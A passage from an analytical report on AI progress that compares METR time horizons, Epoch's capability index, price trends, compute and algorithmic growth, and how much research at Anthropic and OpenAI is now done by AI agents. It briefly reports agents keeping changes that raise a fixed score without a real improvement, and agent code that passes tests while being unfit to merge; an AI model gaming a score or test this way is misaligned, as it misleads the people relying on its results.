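|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 40 hours |

The ECI rose by about a third, while the horizon grew about 600-fold. (The horizons of the first three models are Lee's rounded figures from after the March correction.) From GPT-4 to o1, the ECI rose 16 points and the horizon grew 10-fold. From GPT-5 to Astra, the ECI rose 16 points again and the horizon grew about 13-fold. Equal point gains in the ECI thus go with nearly equal multiplications of the horizon.

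The ECI line bends once, in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after that date, at about 15 points a year, up from about 8. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, that would double the horizon every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures. The ECI has shown little further acceleration since the bend. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as iXBT also reports, but this covers only about a year. Progress at one company can also differ from progress at the frontier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had very roughly doubled.

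A single score hides some differences between fields. Astra has the highest overall ECI of the models compared in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its 164 on the software version is behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

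### Does capability have a natural unit?

Changing the unit used to measure AI capability can change the shape of its growth curve, but not which model is better or when it appeared. Similarly, when a sound's power in watts grows exponentially, its level in decibels, a logarithmic unit, rises in a straight line. This causes no confusion for sound because watts have a physical meaning of their own. General capability has no comparable unit, so the claim that AI capability grows exponentially is incomplete without a stated unit.

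Hours of human work are the best candidate for that unit. A company that needs a 40-hour programming job done pays for 40 hours, regardless of how the software that could do it instead scores on an index. METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems, which a thousand people could divide among themselves, count as one-hour tasks. When a model's horizon doubles, the longest job it can usually complete on its own, among tasks like METR's, is therefore twice as long. The model is not necessarily twice as useful, because if most of a company's work consists of jobs shorter than a day, extending the horizon from one week to two adds little.

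Marcus rejects the premise that human time measures difficulty for a machine. Some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of typing or reading, which a computer does quickly, while models still fail at others that take people seconds. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested how much this matters across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by dropping METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, METR's assumption held fairly well.

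This makes the time horizon a less reliable measure of progress in 2023 and 2024, but it makes the recent speed-up harder to dismiss. Models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, and most of that range lies in the easy stretch. They then took 14 months to get from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, a range where each doubling is a real increase in difficulty. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon is only 5 hours, the low end of its interval, the doubling time in the second period is less than five months, compared with more than six in the first.

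In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks involve no other people or AI agents to work with or compete against, seldom limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also considers the group of people METR timed to be small and biased. These objections weaken METR's estimates of horizon length more than its estimate of the doubling time. If METR's testers took three times as long as a typical expert on every task, all horizons would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error would create a false trend only if it grew with task length, which is possible because most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates.

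A longer horizon may also come partly from spending more on each task. METR limits how much time and text an agent can use, and checks that the limit hasn't held it back. A newer model that keeps making progress for longer will use more of both. If one model solves a two-hour task for $5 and its successor solves a four-hour task for $50, the horizon has doubled, but the cost per hour of human work replaced has risen from $2.50 to $12.50. The horizon doesn't measure that increase in cost, which matters to many users as much as the doubling.

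### What a fixed capability costs

Price avoids some of these problems because it is measured in dollars for AI, just as it is for solar panels or chips. Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The trend in that price is the closest AI equivalent to the historical cost curves for older technologies.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 50-fold a year, halving about every two months, with large differences between benchmarks. MIT FutureTech, a research group, found that the cost of running a whole benchmark falls 5- to 10-fold a year, halving about every 3.6 to 5 months. Both fell faster than the cost of DNA sequencing, which took 10 months to halve and had the fastest decline in Farmer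 and Lafond's table.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the model uses ten times as many tokens, the bill stays the same. Zhu's index of August 2026 tracks the price per task, and it contradicts the claim that prices are falling steeply. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the price of a fixed level of capability or the price of using the newest model. The price of matching an old model can fall sharply every year while customers who always use the newest model pay as much as before, or more, for better work.

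Price is also an imperfect measure of technical progress. A company can cut its prices to win customers without making anything more efficient. Developers can also train a small, cheap model to do well on a popular benchmark, in which case its low price is little evidence of progress on other work. The figures cover only a few years, compared with decades of data for transistors. They support the claim that the price of matching older models on tests has fallen fast, but they cover too short a period to show that the fall is exponential.

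METR has also tried to measure AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers get equal results. With less money the agent gets better results, and with more money the researchers do. Unlike the time horizon, the measure includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments.

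METR estimated AI models' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had made 82 improvements that cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, with much of that time spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models did better, but these results don't give a growth rate, because a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. METR also calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

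### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

The early part of an S-curve, before growth nears its limit, looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good exponential fit today is weak evidence about what comes later. METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the limit.

The formula for a simple S-curve shows why. Its growth rate is the original exponential rate multiplied by (1 − x/L), where x is the current value and L is the ceiling. Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Growth would be only 4% slower than without a ceiling, and a doubling time of 4 months would have lengthened by about five days. No current measurement could detect that. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the effect would be ten times smaller.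 The chart would therefore look the same whether the horizon was a few doublings from levelling off or many.

Flattening benchmark scores are also poor evidence of a slowdown. In Epoch's formula, a model's expected score follows an S-curve even if its capability rises by the same amount every year. The score rises slowly while the test is too hard for the model, rises quickly when the test's difficulty is close to the model's capability, and levels off near 100% because the test has little room left to register further gains. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* described version 1.1 of its task collection as nearly saturated, weeks after METR had enlarged the collection.

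A better argument for an S-curve is that a specific source of recent growth will run out. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. When a developer raises its share of training compute from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much compute even if the total stays flat. After that, its share can at most double. Growth beyond that would have to come from more total compute or better methods.

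The measurements up to November 2026 show no such slowdown on tasks that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks because it needs a clear signal of success. The latest results are much weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has measured this kind of work over a long period, so it isn't yet known whether AI is improving at it exponentially, more slowly, or in steps that a few tests can't reveal.

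## What the growth of AI is made of

METR's hours and Epoch's points both measure the output of AI development. The inputs have been growing exponentially too, some of them much faster than the research effort behind computer chips ever grew. How much of the rise in capability these inputs explain depends on how fast each one grows and how much it contributes.

### Compute, money and staff

Most of the growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates last updated in November. The rate for the world's stock of AI chips comes from *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's January data. The rate for staff comes from the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

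| Input | Growth per year | Period | Range or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier model | 5× | since 2020 | 4× to 6×; few data after 2024 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | – | – |
| World stock of AI chips, in computing power | 3.3× | since 2022 | 2.7× to 4.1× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | about 6× in 2023 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.5× | since 2023 | nearly flat until mid-2024 |
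| Total staff at frontier laboratories | 2× to 3× | 2023–2025 | includes people who do no research |

The fivefold growth in training compute is well documented up to 2024. Since then, companies have published little about their training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's summer 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The fivefold trend may therefore have slowed already.

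Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company can therefore raise its training compute for a while by moving chips from experiments to training, without buying more.

The growth rate of the chip stock is likely to fall. Sales of new computing power are now growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If that continues, growth in the total stock will eventually slow from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year. The table also implies that spending on AI chips grows about 1.7-fold a year, because the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.5-fold. The cost of a single frontier training run has been growing twice as fast as that spending, so the largest runs take up a rising share of the industry's chips.

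Two inputs, staff and training data, are poorly measured. The staff figures count everyone a company employs, including salespeople. Laboratories pay billions of dollars for training data, but nobody has published a reliable growth rate for that spending.

### Algorithmic efficiency is whatever is left over

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it as a residual, the growth in capability that remains after they subtract the effect of more training compute. Economists measure the productivity of whole economies in much the same way. The method's weakness is that any error in the estimates of capability growth or the effect of compute ends up in the residual.

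The usual assumption is that capability depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 8.6-fold a year (e^(14/6.5)). If training compute grew fivefold a year, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 1.7.

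Small changes in the assumptions change that answer a lot. If training compute has only been doubling each year, the residual rises from 1.7 to 4.3. The 6.5 points may also be too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms. If compute alone added only 4 points, the residual would be 6.6 even with fivefold growth in compute.

Published estimates differ even more. Epoch AI describes two main methods. One fits a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many AI systems. The other tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. The second method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or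 more than 200 million-fold.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives the low end of the range, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the high end. The estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and in two studies by Ho and colleagues that Epoch AI summarises fall in between. Several of these studies cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leave out the post-training that follows.

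| Estimate | Growth per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | small models, with model size and data fixed, 2019–2026 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× (2× to 50×) | mostly pretraining, measured with the ECI |
| Epoch AI's Anson Ho, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | all training |
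| MIRI | 16× or 60× | all training, for models catching up, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate is for catching up, or matching a level of capability that another model has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the larger model, so the saving looks like an improvement in algorithms.

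MIRI's two figures come from the same data. The median across capability levels is 16-fold, and a mean using the author's subjective weights is about 60-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author prefers the median because outliers connected with Grok 3 affect it less. Among the statistical models, Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

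About 3-fold a year is still a reasonable working figure for algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of 3- to 4-fold: Epoch's analysis of past models, a guess by Amodei, and a calculation from falling prices that excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

### One year of growth in logarithms

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. The natural logarithms of 5 and 3 are 1.61 and 1.10, which add up to 2.71, the logarithm of 15. Compute contributes 1.61/2.71, or 59%, and algorithms 41%. Other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows give very different shares.

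| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 80% | 20% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% |
| 60× | 300× | 28% | 72% |

Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, which accounts for 0.40 of compute's 1.61. The remaining 1.21 has to come from higher spending. If algorithmic progress is threefold, higher spending supplies about 45% of the year's growth, better chips 15%, and better algorithms and data 40%.

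Much of that last 40% also came from spending, since laboratories used two or three times as many staff each year and most of their research compute to find the improvements. "Algorithms" may also be a misleading name for that 40%. Ho thinks most of the gain came from better data, through filtering, synthetic text and tasks written for training. Gundlach doubts this, because much of the apparent gain from data since 2019 came from using data better, for example by no longer training on the same text many times.

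### Improvements that need scale

The calculation treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by removing algorithmic improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if their separate effects had multiplied.

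The team then compared two designs at different amounts of compute. The LSTM was a common design for language models until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the basis of today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this pattern, the team estimates that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and about 350 at those of 2023. Anyone measuring algorithmic efficiency over those six years would have recorded a large gain from this one invention because training budgets grew.

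The team can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a later correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been just 20-fold, less than ten years of Moore's law would deliver. The growth rate also depends on the baseline. One series of newer transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

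If these results are right, a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 changes nothing, because compute is now the smaller number. Doubling compute to 200 then raises capability to 40,000.

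The speedrun gives a rough idea of how fast effective compute would grow if compute were frozen, since it holds model size and data fixed. At current rates, with compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency growing 2.1-fold by the team's estimate, effective compute would double every three and a half months. With compute frozen and efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year, as in the speedrun, growth would slow to a doubling about every year and a half. Gundlach puts the efficiency rate at around 2.2-fold if better data and better use of it are included, which would mean a doubling about every ten and a half months.

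The evidence for this is limited. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extrapolate from there to models with about a million times as much compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Researchers may also have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their budgets to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

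### The comparison with Moore's law

Sceptics can argue from these figures that AI is repeating the history of chips, where Bloom and colleagues found steady exponential progress that depended on ever more researchers. The comparison holds, and AI has relied on growing inputs even more heavily. The number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold over about 40 years, or 7.5% a year. A laboratory that doubles or triples its staff every year gets there in about two and a half to four years. If the ECI rises by a steady 14 points a year while staff doubles, each person's contribution to that rate halves in a year, whereas for chips it took nearly a decade to halve. (Hiring for sales and support exaggerates the contrast.)

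So exponential progress in AI is not evidence either way about whether it has decoupled from human effort. Growth accounting measures how much of the progress comes from better algorithms, but not whether people or AI systems found those improvements.

The main reply to the sceptics is that compute can grow faster than a research workforce. It takes decades to raise and educate a researcher, and a laboratory with 5,000 staff that tripled every year would need more than ten million people after seven years. Factories have been doubling the world's AI computing power about every seven months, and companies can use any of it to run AI systems that do research work. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Chipmakers couldn't expand their research workforce this way, because transistors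 couldn't replace engineers.

This differs from Moore's law, but the difference matters only to the extent that compute can replace researchers, which remains an open question. Someone also has to pay for the compute, and progress that continues only while investors buy more chips isn't self-sustaining, even if AI does all the research.

### What could run short, and when

The length of training runs may be the first limit on growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, which accounts for part of the growth in compute. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make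 up the difference by using more chips at once.

Reinforcement learning may also run into a shortage of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling it up at the current pace for only one or two years, a period that is now nearly over.

Chip supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply from other companies has grown fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google's TPU line doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Still, training compute can't outgrow chip supply indefinitely. If training compute grows fivefold a year and sales of new computing power grow 2.5-fold, the largest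 training run's share of new capacity doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Data centres take longer to build than models take to train. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, so companies have already had to start on much of the capacity for 2028. In January, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the unit of comparison. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the computing power of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months, compared with the seven months Epoch AI has measured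 since August 2024.

Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. For comparison, the large site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle cost about $35 billion.

Money may be the firmest limit on this growth. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, somewhat slower growth than in training costs, and outside investors already fund most of the laboratories' spending.

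Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but that would be very expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The New Carlisle site uses about 1.1 gigawatts, and four more years at that pace would lead to a site of about 31 gigawatts. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that site would cost nearly $1 trillion, and it would use about six times as much power as New York City. Spending can't grow this much faster than the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster too, a limit Cunningham and colleagues call "running out of GDP."

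## How much AI research is now done by AI

Computing power can grow much faster than a workforce, so it matters how much of the research computers can do. Only the laboratories can observe this directly, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures about themselves in 2026. The share of work done by AI ranges from more than 80% to almost nothing, depending on whether one counts lines of code, hours, finished tasks or ideas.

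### Who writes the code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. These figures cover only code merged, or accepted, into the shared codebase, and leave out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders, who include those, have put the share at 90% or more. Even for merged code, 80% may be slightly low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs, not people, generated some of the rest.

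By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer per day had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a similar change at OpenAI, where code per active contributor is several times what it was in the years before 2025.

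Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The figure counts lines of code, and a long program is no more useful than a short one that does the same job. People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped when code takes less effort to write. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because the company is unlikely to have spent that long on them.

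Code that passes automatic tests may still be unfit to use. METR (2025) gave AI agents using an early-2025 model 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had finished these tasks in 1.3 hours on average. The agents' code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff read the code and found none of it ready to merge. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's employees think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

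### Agent hours and finished tasks

OpenAI reported in September that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. By October, use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time a day, or roughly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

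At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

Agent hours are a poor substitute for human hours, because an agent can spend an afternoon on an approach that fails, and several agents can work on the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute, and OpenAI can't say how much of the increase came from agents.

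Finished tasks are a better measure. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks overall, but the rates differed greatly between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with two from iXBT's account of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

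| Kind of work | Share of tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building software that other work depends on. The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* follow the same pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

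AI can write over 80% of the code at one company and finish only a quarter of one kind of coding task at another. These figures are compatible because an agent can write every line of a program and still need a person to get it working. OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The code an agent writes in such a task still adds to AI's share, even though the agent had human help.

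The same caution applies to OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that finishes such a task once in five attempts could arguably meet it, though that rate would be unacceptable in a human intern.

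Anthropic reports much higher success rates, but they can't be compared with OpenAI's because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies use an AI system to grade the results. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without corrections.

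Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and this can push the rates in either direction. If researchers keep the hardest work for themselves, agents look better than they are. But some of the tasks they hand over are ambiguous or impossible, and others fail because a tool breaks, so the rates can also understate what agents can do. Naam, who is sceptical of fast timelines, adjusts OpenAI's rates upward to account for such failures. He also notes that Google has published a similar chart of its staff's use of AI, but for only one period, and that Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI.

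### Research projects run by agents

Research involves more than completing tasks that someone else has defined. Anthropic has tested Claude on two kinds of larger project, the first of which is close to pure engineering. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

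These factors depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing models on the same code is more reliable and shows a very large improvement in 11 months. It is less clear how much this helps at the frontier. METR (2026) lists several reasons for caution about agents' contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest. The winning ideas may have been in the agents' training data. Training a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns) is very different from training one with more than 100 billion, and it is unclear how faster pretraining combines with the rest of AI research.

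The second project came closer to ordinary science. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own performance was the lowest expected result, and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers was the highest. Researchers score a method by how much of this gap it closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the well-trained strong model gets 80%, a method that reaches 70% has closed half the gap.

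Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, a rate at which few employers could hire skilled researchers.

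The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic deploys. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Agents given a fixed scoring rule can try many variants and keep whatever raises the score, and some of those changes may work only in the setting where the agents found them. Human researchers make this mistake too, but they can ask whether a better score still means a better answer to the original question.

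*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed score. The team describes the set-up in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents those questions and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing time. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The papers' researchers were also the people best able to judge the results, since they had just done the same research themselves.

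The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew they were reading an AI's answer to their own question, which may have made them judge it more harshly. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the outcome fits the rest of the evidence. Agents can now do the engineering for a whole project, and they do far better when success can be measured numerically than when someone has to judge the quality of the work.

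### Choosing, judging and reviewing

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models each session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

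The 64% win rate is less impressive than it looks because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because each model faced the same moments. But there were only 129 of these moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

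People still make almost all of the larger decisions, at least at OpenAI. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August the agents produced more text in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. Measuring the amount of text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

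OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining staff credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all of the ideas behind both models. People may tend to remember an idea as their own, so these answers could understate the agents' contribution.

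Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. An agent can lead a project in this sense even if it didn't choose the project, so the figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that agents do little planning.

Anthropic argues that Claude would speed up research even if it never learned to choose good problems, because each person could direct many more projects. It takes seriously the objection that AI doing everything else may matter little if people still make the important choices. Its answer is that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which it says Claude does well.

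The history of algorithms is partial evidence against this answer. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 to two changes, one of them the transformer, and found that small fixes contributed little by comparison. But their estimate doesn't cover post-training, where trial and error may matter more. Agents could also help people find major ideas by letting them test more candidates. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now try out some experimental tools in one day instead of several.

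As agents produce more, people spend more of their time checking the results. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have many more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. OpenAI researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone must read closely before using it at scale. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

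AI may also take over part of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. One pretraining researcher there still thinks he is better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but he has no confidence that this will last.

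### How much more one researcher gets done

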